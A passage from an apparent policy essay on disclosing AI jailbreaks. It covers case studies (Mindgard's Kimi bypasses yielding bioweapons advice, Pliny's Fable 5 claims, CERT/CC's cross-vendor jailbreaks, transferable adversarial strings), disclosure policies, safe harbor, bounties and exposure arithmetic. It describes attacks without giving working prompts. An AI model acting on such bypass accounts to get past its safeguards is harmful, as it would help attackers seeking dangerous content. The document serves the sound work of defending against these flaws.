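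The third case concerns Mindgard, a British company that tests AI security, and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models. bdnews24.com's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026) relays the BBC's account. The fourth case concerns Pliny the Liberator, who publicized the disputed jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026 and claimed another in July but withheld it.

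| Finder and claim | Told privately | Reply | Wait before publication | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues: ChatGPT reveals training data | OpenAI | Not public | 90 days | The full method |
| Ben-Gurion team: a universal jailbreak | Developers of the affected models | Some silent, others called it out of scope | Unknown | A paper on the results |
| Mindgard: jailbreaks of Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm | Moonshot | None until the BBC asked for comment | 47 days | Findings without key details |
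| Pliny, June: a jailbreak of Fable 5 | No known private report | Anthropic disputed the claim in the press | Days at most | Screenshots and an alleged system prompt |
| Pliny, July: another jailbreak | Unknown | Unknown | Still withheld, as far as is known | No usable details |

Nasr and colleagues followed ordinary software practice most closely. They found the attack in July, told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November. OpenAI had three months to protect its hosted model, and publishing the full method then let others check a surprising claim. But they warned that blocking one attack doesn't remove the model's underlying tendency to memorize data.

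The Ben-Gurion team had less to keep secret. Landymore reports that the technique was already more than seven months old and still worked on many of the models. A private report can't keep attackers from learning such a technique, but it can show developers that their defences still fail. The account of the developers' replies comes from the researchers, who called the replies "underwhelming". It doesn't match each reply to a company, so outsiders can't check whether a company had a good reason for refusing.

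Mindgard e-mailed Moonshot on 27 July 2026, wrote again a week later and published a blog post on 12 September. Moonshot made contact only after the BBC approached it that month. It then welcomed outside testing and began an internal review, though it told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" in its own tests. A model can have a high average refusal rate and still be reliably jailbroken, because most test prompts may be much cruder than the jailbreak.

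The claims about Kimi also need care. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* points out that Mindgard didn't establish whether the model's advice on biological weapons or assassinations would work, and Mindgard sells the kind of testing that produced the finding. But according to Geekweek, Mindgard withheld the main technical details needed to reproduce the bypass, so it put pressure on Moonshot without giving readers a working jailbreak.

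Mindgard reported two problems that need different treatment. The first was that Mindgard believed a jailbroken K2.6 could let hackers run code on Moonshot's computers and connect to the internet. Moonshot can fix that by changing its own service, so a private report with a deadline is suitable. The second problem was the copies of Kimi that people have downloaded, and waiting longer to publish wouldn't have protected anyone from those.

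SecurityWeek reports that Pliny's June post included screenshots covering cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The screenshots can't settle the dispute with Anthropic, because readers can't tell from them whether the answers went beyond what the model would normally provide, or whether they would help an attacker.

No public record appears to show whether Anthropic received the July jailbreak, confirmed it or fixed it. The jailbreak may have been real and may still work, or later changes may have blocked it by accident. The Fable 5 suspension had also given finders a new reason to hold back, since someone who likes using a model may hesitate to publish anything that could get it suspended again.

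Withholding a jailbreak protects the public from copycats, but it doesn't help get the flaw fixed unless the developer receives the jailbreak. A finder who wants credit later can publish a cryptographic hash of her report, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the text. When she releases the report, anyone can confirm that she wrote it before the date of the hash, though not that the jailbreak worked.

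### Transluce's policy and the AEF-1 standard

Most finders decide case by case whether and when to publish, but organisations that test models professionally increasingly write their rules down. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, issued its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. The policy divides flaws into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before it tells the public. It counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if the flaw is reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable, malicious people can use it to do concrete harm in the near term, and a specific, feasible fix exists. The category covers ordinary data breaches and the few most serious safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks and those that help with hacking or biological weapons. For publicly available systems,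 Transluce generally won't delay publication for more than 60 days after notifying the developer, unless it agrees on an extension with a developer that is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

Transluce mostly studies behavioural flaws, including flattery of users, deception, hate speech and bad responses to people in mental distress. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer about these flaws before publishing. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, attackers gain little from learning about it, while parents may want to know at once so they can choose another product.

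The division seems sensible, since secrecy is useful mainly when the details help attackers. How the policy treats a universal jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix is less clear. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but its definition of a security vulnerability requires a feasible fix. The policy's exceptions partly resolve this. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, especially when nobody can patch the affected model, as with open weights, and it may give the developer more detail than it publishes.

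Other exceptions protect the testing. Transluce may withhold some of its attack prompts so that it can later check whether a developer has fixed the general problem or only blocked the examples it received. It may also skip the advance warning if a developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbor, or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This gives developers a reason to offer safe harbor, since without it they may first learn of a flaw from the press.

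Transluce wrote the policy to meet AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. Requirement 5.4 of the standard requires evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find. By Transluce's account, the requirement is only to have a policy, and Transluce chose the 60 days itself. Two evaluators could therefore both meet the standard and give developers different amounts of time.

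SecureBio, another evaluator that follows AEF-1, withholds hazardous material but does not let developers redact results that make them look bad. If it redacts anything, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

Evaluators that work inside a developer's systems have less freedom to publish. Transluce acknowledges that a binding non-disclosure agreement may stop it from following its policy, and promises only to keep to the policy's spirit as far as the agreement allows. The teacher, who has agreed only to the terms of use, may be freer to publish than a professional with privileged access.

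### What safe harbor covers

Safe harbor is a developer's promise not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith and within stated rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., March 2024) proposed a legal promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted disclosure rules, and a technical promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for that work. To keep ordinary abusers from claiming the same protection, developers could let universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, or offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

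To most finders, a promise not to close their account matters more than a promise not to sue. Lawsuits are expensive and attract publicity, but a developer can close an account in seconds, and may do so automatically before anyone has seen the finder's report. A ban can end the project of a researcher who needs the model every day.

Many existing promises to finders were written for computer security. IBM (2025) protects people who access a computer solely to test or investigate "a security flaw or vulnerability", if they avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. Getting an IBM chatbot to leak a customer's records clearly counts as investigating a security flaw, but showing that it gives worse financial advice to women probably doesn't, although both reveal flaws. OpenAI invites "hackers acting in good faith" to report vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws, but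 a finder can't tell from the invitation alone which tests might lead to her losing an account.

On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) tried to close this gap with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of authorizations and legal protections for people who test AI systems. CyberScoop reports that it builds on HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research and is meant to include AI safety research and work on unintended behaviour. A shared text saves finders from interpreting different legal wording at every company.

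A company's safe harbor can cover only tests of its own systems, so a promise from Cursor wouldn't stop Anthropic from suspending someone who jailbroke Claude inside Cursor. It also can't bind prosecutors. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges under the main federal hacking law over good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't cover private lawsuits or other countries' laws.

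A finder can also lose protection through the way she discloses. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* excludes research conducted for extortion, and refers the two sides to common security practice if they disagree about good faith. A disclosure deadline is not extortion, since the finder asks for a fix and applies the same publication terms to every developer. Offering to stay silent for money starts to look like extortion, so she should keep any discussion of a bounty separate from the publication date. Publishing before the date in a programme's rules may also put her outside its safe harbor, so she should check those rules before testing.

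### Do payment and confidentiality bring more private reports?

Some finders publish early even when doing so may lose them a prize. In August 2025 OpenAI released its open-weight GPT-OSS models together with a $500,000 challenge to find new risks in them. Pliny publicly announced a jailbreak almost immediately, and Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbroken on day 1* (2025) inferred that this had probably hurt Pliny's chances of a prize. Someone with a large following may value the audience more than an uncertain share of the money.

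A bounty is often less attractive than its advertised prize suggests. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of its ChatGPT agent that got answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions. A finder who thought she had a 5 per cent chance of being first would have an expected payout of $1,250, possibly for weeks of work under a non-disclosure agreement. A finder who came second might have an equally dangerous jailbreak but would have less reason to report it.

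The best evidence on how payment affects reporting comes from ordinary software. In *Hacking for Good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used HackerOne data to estimate how the number of valid reports changes with the size of bounties. They found a price elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for the median programme, which means that doubling the bounty would bring only about 7 to 15 per cent more reports. They concluded that reputation, experience and other rewards matter a great deal to finders. Their estimate covers the effect of raising a bounty, not of offering one at all. Reports to the curl project doubled after it stopped paying, but AI tools were making flaws much easier to find at the same time.

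Payment can draw effort to a specific target. In February 2025, Anthropic publicly challenged people to break its Constitutional Classifiers. The 339 participants held over 300,000 chats, and Anthropic paid four of them a total of $55,000. The challenge was also a public contest with a clear test of success, so nobody can tell how many would have joined for the money alone. It shows that people will attack a model when invited, but finders who already have a jailbreak may behave differently.

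Confidentiality rules with no end date probably reduce private reporting because they deny many finders the credit they want. A short embargo is much less of a burden on finders and gives the developer time to act. Payment might compensate some professionals for a longer silence, but it does little for an academic who needs to publish or a finder whose report the developer has refused to consider.

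Anthropic could provide better evidence than anyone has so far, because it runs both a paid bounty and the unpaid Fable 5 programme that lets finders publish. If it released how many valid reports each programme receives and how many finders went public first, outsiders could compare how strongly money and permission to publish appeal to finders. The comparison would be rough, because the two programmes cover different safeguards and probably attract different people.

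## What publication gives attackers and defenders

Suppose the teacher has waited three months for a reply and decides to publish the jailbreak. Some readers will want to misuse it, but her post may also lead the developer to fix it sooner. Whether she does more good than harm depends mainly on how many attackers would have found the jailbreak without her and how much her post speeds up the fix.

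### How much to reveal

The teacher could announce only that she got past the chatbot's safeguards on several dangerous subjects. Attackers would then know that a jailbreak is possible, so they might search longer before giving up. The announcement would also warn schools and companies that use the chatbot, and put pressure on the developer.

She could go further and describe the type of flaw, for example that it is in the filter that reads users' messages and not in the model's training. Attackers would then know where to look. But other developers would know which part of their own systems to test, and a company that had built a product on the chatbot could add its own filter.

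If she releases the working prompt, attackers don't have to search for it, but anyone can check her claim and, later, whether the fix works. CSET recommends that disclosures about machine-learning systems try harder to include a working demonstration. Customers often adapt a model, and they may not be able to tell whether a flaw affects their version without trying the demonstration. That is a good reason to give the prompt to those customers, but not to release it to everyone.

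The level of detail in a publication affects who benefits from it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. They argue that the people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A description of the type of flaw mainly helps attackers skilled enough to rebuild the prompt from it, while a working prompt also helps people with hardly any skill. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that publishing research without practical tools often leads others to make them, so a vague description may not protect anyone for long.

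The developer doesn't need any of this to be public, because a private report with the full prompt gives its engineers as much information as a post would. Publication only puts pressure on the developer and gives the information to everyone else.

### Attacks on software after disclosure

The best-known measurement of what attackers do with a published flaw comes from ordinary software. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) summarizes their study of attacks that exploit a vulnerability before its public disclosure. They took publicly listed vulnerabilities and used records from the antivirus company Symantec to identify malicious files that exploited them. They then searched the download history of 11 million computers for each file's first appearance. If a file appeared before the disclosure date, attackers had known about the vulnerability before the public did.

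Bilge and Dumitras found 18 such vulnerabilities, disclosed between 2008 and 2011. Before disclosure, the attacks lasted 312 days on average, and 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities were used against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, between 183 and 85,000 more malicious files exploiting them appeared each day, and attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000. While the vulnerabilities were secret, mostly a few attackers had exploited them against a few targets for a long time, and disclosure brought in many more attackers.

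The increase in harm was probably smaller than that, because Bilge and Dumitras counted files rather than victims. One attacker can repackage the same exploit as thousands of different files, though the researchers doubt that this explains the whole rise. Some of the computers under attack would also have had a patch by then. These 18 vulnerabilities aren't typical either, because attackers had already chosen them as worth using.

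*Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) cites estimates that attackers exploit about 15 per cent of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, and that the share is falling. In Bilge and Dumitras's data, 42 per cent of the vulnerabilities exploited after disclosure were exploited within 30 days. If both figures hold generally, only about 6 in 100 disclosed vulnerabilities are exploited within a month.

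Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, found that developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days once someone had found an exploitable vulnerability. That figure is old, and attackers probably move faster now that AI models can do part of the work. A jailbreak has no such delay, because the published prompt is already the exploit and an attacker only has to paste it into a chat window.

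### Does disclosure speed up the fix?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied vendors' response times using records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. At that rate, an average response time of 90 days would fall to about 36.

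This is good evidence that publicity makes software vendors patch faster, but the size of the effect is less certain. Disclosure was not random, so the vulnerabilities that became public may differ from the rest in ways that also affect how fast vendors patch them. A quick patch may also be a poor one. A developer under public pressure to fix a jailbreak may block the exact published prompt and leave close variants working.

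Disclosure can also hurt attackers who already know about the flaw. Bilge and Dumitras report that buyers of secret exploits sometimes pay in instalments and stop paying once a patch appears. Similarly, someone who had built a fraud business on one jailbreak would lose that business when the developer fixed the flaw.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret protects people only until attackers find it themselves. Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, over half of them for vulnerabilities that were still unknown to the public. On average, an exploit and its vulnerability lasted 6.9 years. About a quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. They estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile of zero-day vulnerabilities within a year.

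*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate, with people independently rediscovering 12.7 per cent of vulnerabilities. The rate was 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser and 21.9 per cent for the Android operating system. These figures revise the paper's first version, which gave 15 to 20 per cent within a year. Schneier repeated that range in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, but *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) soon acknowledged two mistakes in the first version.

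The two results differ partly because the studies cover different vulnerabilities. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws from a private collection, whose owners had reason to prefer ones that others would miss. The other study included flaws in Chrome and Android, which attract many researchers who report what they find. Both studies can count only discoveries that came to light, so neither would include a flaw that an attacker found and kept secret.

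Jailbreaks are probably easier to rediscover than software vulnerabilities, because anyone with access to a chatbot can look for one. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes a study of how 92 people with varied expertise write jailbreaks, and a prototype that generates them automatically. It did not measure how often two people find the same jailbreak. A developer could estimate this by counting how many of the reports it receives describe a technique that another finder had already sent in.

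### An illustrative model of exposure

Suppose each attacker has a 0.2 per cent chance per day of finding the teacher's jailbreak independently. If she keeps it private, the developer fixes it after T days. If she publishes it, every attacker has it immediately, but the developer fixes it in 10 days.

Let h be the daily chance, here 0.002. Under secrecy, the expected number of days for which an attacker can use the jailbreak is

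T − (1 − e^(−hT))/h.

The fraction is the average time until the attacker finds the jailbreak or the developer fixes it, whichever comes first. Subtracting it from T gives the average number of days the attacker can use the jailbreak. That is 90 − 82.4 = 7.6 days for a private fix in 90 days, and 120 − 106.7 = 13.3 days for a fix in 120 days. Publication gives every attacker 10 days, so it does less harm only if the private fix would take longer than about 103 days.

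Exposure rises faster than the waiting time, because a longer wait lets more attackers find the jailbreak and gives each of them longer to use it. When hT is small, exposure is roughly hT²/2, so halving the time to a private fix cuts exposure to about a quarter.

The table gives the break-even point for other assumptions. Publication does less harm only if the private fix would take longer than the number of days shown.

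| Daily chance of finding the jailbreak | Public fix in 3 days | Public fix in 10 days | Public fix in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 7% a year) | 174 | 320 | 558 |
| 0.2% (about 52% a year) | 56 | 103 | 184 |
| 2% (almost certain within a year) | 18 | 35 | 67 |

The top row is closest to the rediscovery rates for software, but even that rate may be too high for a single attacker, since the software studies counted a rediscovery by anyone. If jailbreaks were as hard to find as software vulnerabilities, publishing would do less harm only if the teacher expected to wait most of a year. An expected wait of five weeks is enough if jailbreaks are much easier to find.

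The speed of the public fix is just as uncertain. Under government pressure, Anthropic blocked the technique in Amazon's report within about three weeks of Fable 5's release. The technique the Ben-Gurion team tested still worked on many models after more than seven months. With a public fix in 210 days and a daily chance of 0.2 per cent, publication would do less harm only if the private fix took more than about 540 days.

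A developer may also decide not to fix a public flaw. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* describes a method for getting Claude to attack computer networks. The security company LayerX had reported the method to Anthropic, but it still worked weeks later. Blocking it might have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own networks, so publicity alone wouldn't necessarily lead to a fix.

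### Announcements, deadlines and sharing

Suppose, in the same calculation, that the teacher announces the jailbreak without the prompt. Attackers search harder, which raises the daily chance of discovery from 0.2 to 1 per cent, and public pressure brings a fix in 20 days. Exposure is then about 1.9 days, compared with 7.6 days for a private fix in 90 days and 10 days for full publication. The announcement is better than the private fix as long as the flaw is fixed within about 41 days. These figures are invented, but they show why an announcement can be better than either secrecy or full publication.

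She could instead report privately and publish the prompt if the developer misses a deadline. With the original 0.2 per cent, waiting 30 days adds about 0.9 days of exposure, and publishing after that adds another 10. Waiting is therefore better than publishing at once if the developer has more than about a 9 per cent chance of fixing the jailbreak within 30 days. Waiting 90 days adds 7.6 days of exposure if the fix comes only at the end, so the chance of a fix would have to be above 76 per cent.

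The model leaves out sharing between attackers, which can change the result greatly. With 1,000 attackers, about two find the jailbreak each day at first. Suppose 1 in 100 of those who find it posts it where all the others will see it. Exposure from a 90-day private fix then rises from 7.6 days to roughly 50, and the break-even point falls from 103 days to about five weeks. Whether secrecy will last therefore depends on how freely attackers share, as well as how hard the jailbreak is to find.

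The daily chance of rediscovery is also unlikely to stay constant. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original vulnerability's disclosure, possibly because a new feature or testing tool leads many people to the same flaw at once. The release of a new model could likewise lead many people to the same jailbreak, which would make private reports most urgent in the weeks after release.

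Counting days of use also suits some harms better than others. Someone who writes fraudulent messages with a jailbroken model needs it every day and loses it when the developer fixes the flaw, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need it for only an hour and can then keep the answers. For that kind of misuse, the number of attackers who ever get the jailbreak matters more than how long they have it. In the original example, about 16 per cent of attackers get the jailbreak during a 90-day private fix, while publication gives it to all of them, however quickly the developer then fixes the flaw. This is a strong argument against publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons, even when the developer is slow to fix the flaw.

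### Why AI might differ from software

Shevlane and Dafoe think people in AI have borrowed too readily from software security. They argue that publishing a software vulnerability often helps defenders because the vendor can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users can get it automatically over the internet. They add that attackers might well have found the flaw anyway.

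Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

Much AI misuse resembles the lock problem because it exploits how people live and work. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. The attack worked because people recognize each other by voice, a habit that no software patch can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software vulnerabilities does. They leave aside the other benefits of open research, such as scientific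 progress.

Arguments about publishing research papers and text generators such as GPT-2 apply unevenly to jailbreaks, which are ways past a chatbot's safeguards. How well they apply depends heavily on whether the developer hosts the model or has released its weights.

### Hosted models

A jailbreak of a hosted model is easier to deal with than a cloned voice because the developer can change the model's safeguards for every user at once, though the fix may be incomplete.

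How likely attackers are to find a jailbreak on their own depends on the subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had broken every model it had tried. On one model, his team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Davies calls time a rough measure, and his team is highly skilled. Still, publishing a jailbreak for a well-defended subject saves attackers much more work than publishing an easy one.

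Shevlane and Dafoe also consider whether defenders would have found the flaw themselves. Large technology companies have many experts, so publishing may teach them little. If the developer's experts missed the teacher's jailbreak, she can tell them privately. Smaller developers and customers learn the most from publication, because they have fewer people looking for jailbreaks and may not be on anyone's notification list.

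Detection helps a developer that hosts its model more than Shevlane and Dafoe expected it to help defenders in general. They point out that attackers can train an AI system against a detector until it can evade the detector. The researchers who built Grover, a model that generates fake news articles, found that the articles its detector missed were harder to catch afterwards unless the detector trained on many of them. A developer that hosts its model can keep its detector private, search its logs for a published prompt and close the accounts that used it. Attackers can still reword the prompt, and the developer has to find the abuse among a huge number of ordinary requests.

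### Open-weight models

Publishing a flaw in an open-weight model can't fix the copies people already have. In the exposure model, if h is 0.002 and nobody fixes the flaw for a year, each attacker can use it for about 106 days if it is kept secret and 365 days if it is published. By that calculation, someone who finds a jailbreak in an open-weight model should almost never publish it.

Publishing a jailbreak gives little extra help to attackers who hold a model's weights and know they can alter the model to remove its safeguards altogether. Davies saw much less progress in protecting models whose weights attackers can change. In The Spokesman-Review, Noam Schwartz of the AI security company Alice says that removing safeguards was very complicated a year earlier but that people can now do it from a phone.

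Many people use open-weight models through a website that somebody else runs. They can't alter a model's weights to remove its safeguards, so a jailbreak helps them. The website's operator can add a filter, but only if it knows about the flaw. The developer may have no list of these operators, so a public warning may be the only practical way to reach them all. The warning can describe the type of flaw and recommend a filter without including the jailbreak prompt.

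### How far published jailbreaks spread

People were sharing jailbreaks openly soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Do Anything Now* (2023) is an early study of prompts that were already circulating. In May 2026, The Spokesman-Review reported that some methods are widely shared online, while other people hoard new jailbreaks so that developers won't block them before they can be used.

Davies provides some evidence of how much work a public jailbreak can save. His team broke one model in about 10 minutes using a public attack the team already knew, but needed more than seven hours to break a model released six months later. He attributes the general improvement more to companies' investment in safeguards, such as separate filters, than to models becoming more capable. The comparison shows that a known attack can still work against a new model and that a developer can force attackers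 to find a different attack, but it doesn't isolate the effect of publication because the two models had different safeguards.

None of these studies measures whether misuse rose after someone published a jailbreak. View counts are weak evidence of a rise, since most viewers may just be curious, and a researcher's test of a public prompt shows only that the prompt works. Known cases of misuse don't answer the question either. The Spokesman-Review reports that Anthropic's monitoring uncovered Chinese state-sponsored hackers using Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies, but it doesn't connect the hackers to any published jailbreak.

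A developer could use its own logs to find out whether a published jailbreak mostly attracts people testing it or people misusing it. It would choose several published jailbreaks and count the accounts that used each one, including reworded versions, in the weeks before and after publication. It would then check how many of those accounts got harmful answers and compare them with accounts using jailbreaks that had stayed private. The comparison would need care, because a developer can recognize a technique in its logs only after learning about it, and may look harder for it after publication. Even a rough count would be enough to answer the question.

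### Skilled attackers already know

People who favour publication often argue that skilled attackers already have such methods, so secrecy only keeps the public ignorant. The reports of hoarding suggest that this is sometimes true. In examining 18 vulnerabilities, Bilge and Dumitras also found attackers using flaws for months before anyone else knew about them.

But Shevlane and Dafoe advise considering the whole population of wrongdoers, not just the most capable. A government's hackers may learn nothing from the teacher's post, while a petty fraudster who could never have written the prompt can now copy it. If a fraudster and a government hacker would each do the same damage, publication is harmful mainly because there are many more fraudsters.

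If some attackers already know about a flaw, publication can still be the better choice when it brings a faster fix. In the original example, suppose 20 per cent of attackers already have the jailbreak. A private fix in 90 days gives them the full 90 days to use the jailbreak, which raises the average over all attackers from 7.6 days to about 24. Publication with a fix in 10 days is clearly better in this case, and it is better once about 3 per cent of attackers already have the jailbreak.

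If the fix takes 90 days either way, publication raises the average time an attacker can use the jailbreak from 24 days to 90. In that case, some attackers already having the jailbreak does not justify publishing it, because the post helps the other 80 per cent and does not hinder those who already had it.

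## Flaws shared by many developers, and who coordinates the response

Suppose the teacher, before publishing anything, tries her jailbreak on seven other companies' chatbots and it works on all of them. If she publishes as soon as the first developer has fixed it, she exposes everyone who uses the other seven. She has to tell eight developers and decide how long to wait for the slowest, or find a coordinator who will do both for her.

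### Why one jailbreak works on several models

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues gave the best-known early demonstration of a flaw shared by different developers' models. Their software searched for strings of text that made small open-weight models answer harmful requests. They then tried the same strings on companies' closed models, whose inner workings they couldn't see. GPT-3.5 complied with most of the requests and Google's PaLM 2 with about two-thirds, but Anthropic's Claude 2 with only about 2 per cent.

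Finders have since bypassed several companies' safeguards without special software. In 2025 CERT/CC published a note on two jailbreaks that used ordinary conversation and worked on seven or eight companies' chatbots with almost identical wording.

Nobody has fully explained why jailbreaks transfer between models, but similar training may be part of the reason. Developers train their models on much the same public text and teach them to refuse by similar methods. Some also train their models on another model's answers. Vicuna, one of the open-weight models in the 2023 study, was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, which may be why the strings worked so well on GPT-3.5.

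The Claude 2 result shows that a flaw in one model doesn't always transfer to another, and developers' filters differ too. The teacher therefore has to test each chatbot to know whom to tell, and this testing may breach eight companies' terms of use. Stanford CRFM says that some finders tell only one developer and overlook the others whose systems have the same flaw.

### Eight reports and one embargo

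To report the flaw to all eight developers, the teacher has to fill in eight separate forms. Some of the developers will not accept reports of jailbreaks, and others may ask her to agree to confidentiality terms that stop her from warning the rest.

She also needs one publication date for everyone. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* aims for the agency, the vendor and the finder to publish simultaneously, which is much harder to arrange with eight vendors than with one. If each developer independently has a 90 per cent chance of fixing the jailbreak within 45 days, the chance that all eight meet that deadline is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent.

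The wait can also be long. Suppose a fix takes 30 days on average and the times follow an exponential distribution, in which most fixes are quick and a few take very long. The fastest of the eight developers then needs about 4 days on average, while the slowest needs

30 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 82 days.

The developer with the fewest staff effectively determines how long the embargo lasts. The teacher could publish without waiting for that developer, but the developer's users would bear the consequences, and they have no say in how many people it hires.

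### Two jailbreaks reported through CERT/CC

CERT/CC contacted the developers of chatbots affected by two jailbreaks and published a note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211), on 25 April 2025. David Kuzsmar reported the first jailbreak, which worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. Jacob Liddle reported the second, which worked on all of these except Meta AI.

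| Developer | CERT/CC's notice | Days before publication | Published reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Statement dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

DeepSeek called the reported jailbreak a traditional one because, it said, nothing had leaked. The example it received apparently showed the model revealing its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and internal parameters, but DeepSeek said the model had made these up. The note's vendor list accordingly marks DeepSeek "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although the main text includes it among the affected services.

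CERT/CC also wrote in the note that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. But the note includes a statement only from DeepSeek, and CERT/CC recorded that it had received none from the other six vendors listed. Some developers may have made changes without giving CERT/CC anything to publish, but readers can't tell which chatbots were safe from the jailbreak on the day of publication. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, isn't in the list of vendors.

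CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but thought the number of affected services made misuse more likely. The two finders benefited a lot from going through a coordinator, since they didn't have to chase seven companies and their findings were published despite the lack of replies. But CERT/CC couldn't make anyone answer or give every company equal time, and X had about a third as long as OpenAI. The note doesn't explain why X was notified late.

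### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

The software industry's best-known attempt at a large embargo concerned Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that could let one program read another's data. They affected most computers then in use. Google's Project Zero reported the flaws to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017, and other research teams found them independently that year.

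The chip makers couldn't solve the problem alone, because operating systems and cloud services had to change too. More companies learned of it over the following months, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, though there seems to be no complete public list of those told. Project Zero made an exception to its 90-day rule, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, seven months after the first report.

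They ended up publishing six days before that date. Linux programmers work in public, and late in 2017 outsiders noticed them rushing through a large change to how the system handles memory, with little explanation. Just after Christmas an AMD engineer posted a note on why AMD's chips didn't need the change, which was a strong clue to the flaw in the other chips. The Register, a technology news site, published the story on 2 January, and the companies released their findings the next day.

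Many organisations that had to protect users were unprepared. The team behind FreeBSD, another operating system, heard about the flaws only in late December, and many smaller cloud companies and the US government found out when the public did. Intel later told Congress that it hadn't informed officials because it had seen no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. CERT/CC wasn't told either, and its first advisory recommended replacing the processor. It soon changed this to installing updates.

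A jailbreak of hosted models is less likely to leak in the same way, because a developer can add a filter without showing anyone the code. But the bias towards large companies would probably remain. A finder who knows people at OpenAI and Google will naturally contact them first, and a small developer whose model has the same flaw may learn of it from the news.

### How many organisations to tell

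Each organisation that knows about a jailbreak can protect its own users, but it can also leak it. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so before the fixes are ready. The chance of at least one leak among n organisations is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 8 per cent for eight organisations, 39 per cent for 50 and 87 per cent for 200.

Telling one more organisation adds at most one percentage point to the risk of a leak. If early notice prevents about as much harm per user as a leak would cause, it is worth telling any organisation that serves more than about 1 per cent of all users. The added risk shrinks as the group grows, because a large group will probably leak the secret anyway. With 200 organisations in the group, one more adds about 0.13 percentage points.

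Real leaks aren't this regular, and some organisations are far more careful than others. The number of users isn't the only thing that matters either, since a small company whose chatbot advises laboratories may matter more than a large one whose chatbot writes greeting cards. But an organisation that can't act on the information should hear last, however trustworthy it is. A coordinator can also vary the detail, giving the full prompt to developers who need it to test a fix and only a description to companies that have built products on their models.

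### The proposal for a coordination centre

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and 33 co-authors, 2025) proposes a system for shared flaws. Stanford CRFM's summary divides the system into three parts.

Finders would fill in a standard AI Flaw Report that identifies the system, says when and how the flaw appeared, names the policy it violates and includes tags to help with ranking. Developers would run reporting programmes instead of providing just an e-mail address. These programmes would accept anonymous reports, cover safety as well as security, and exempt finders who follow the rules from legal action. FLARE-AI, which came later and involved some of the same people, supplies much of the reporting form.

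A Disclosure Coordination Center would receive the reports and pass them to everyone who can help fix the flaws, which could include suppliers of training data, model developers, websites that distribute or host models, app makers and government agencies. The public would be told after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the embargo and handle requests to extend it.

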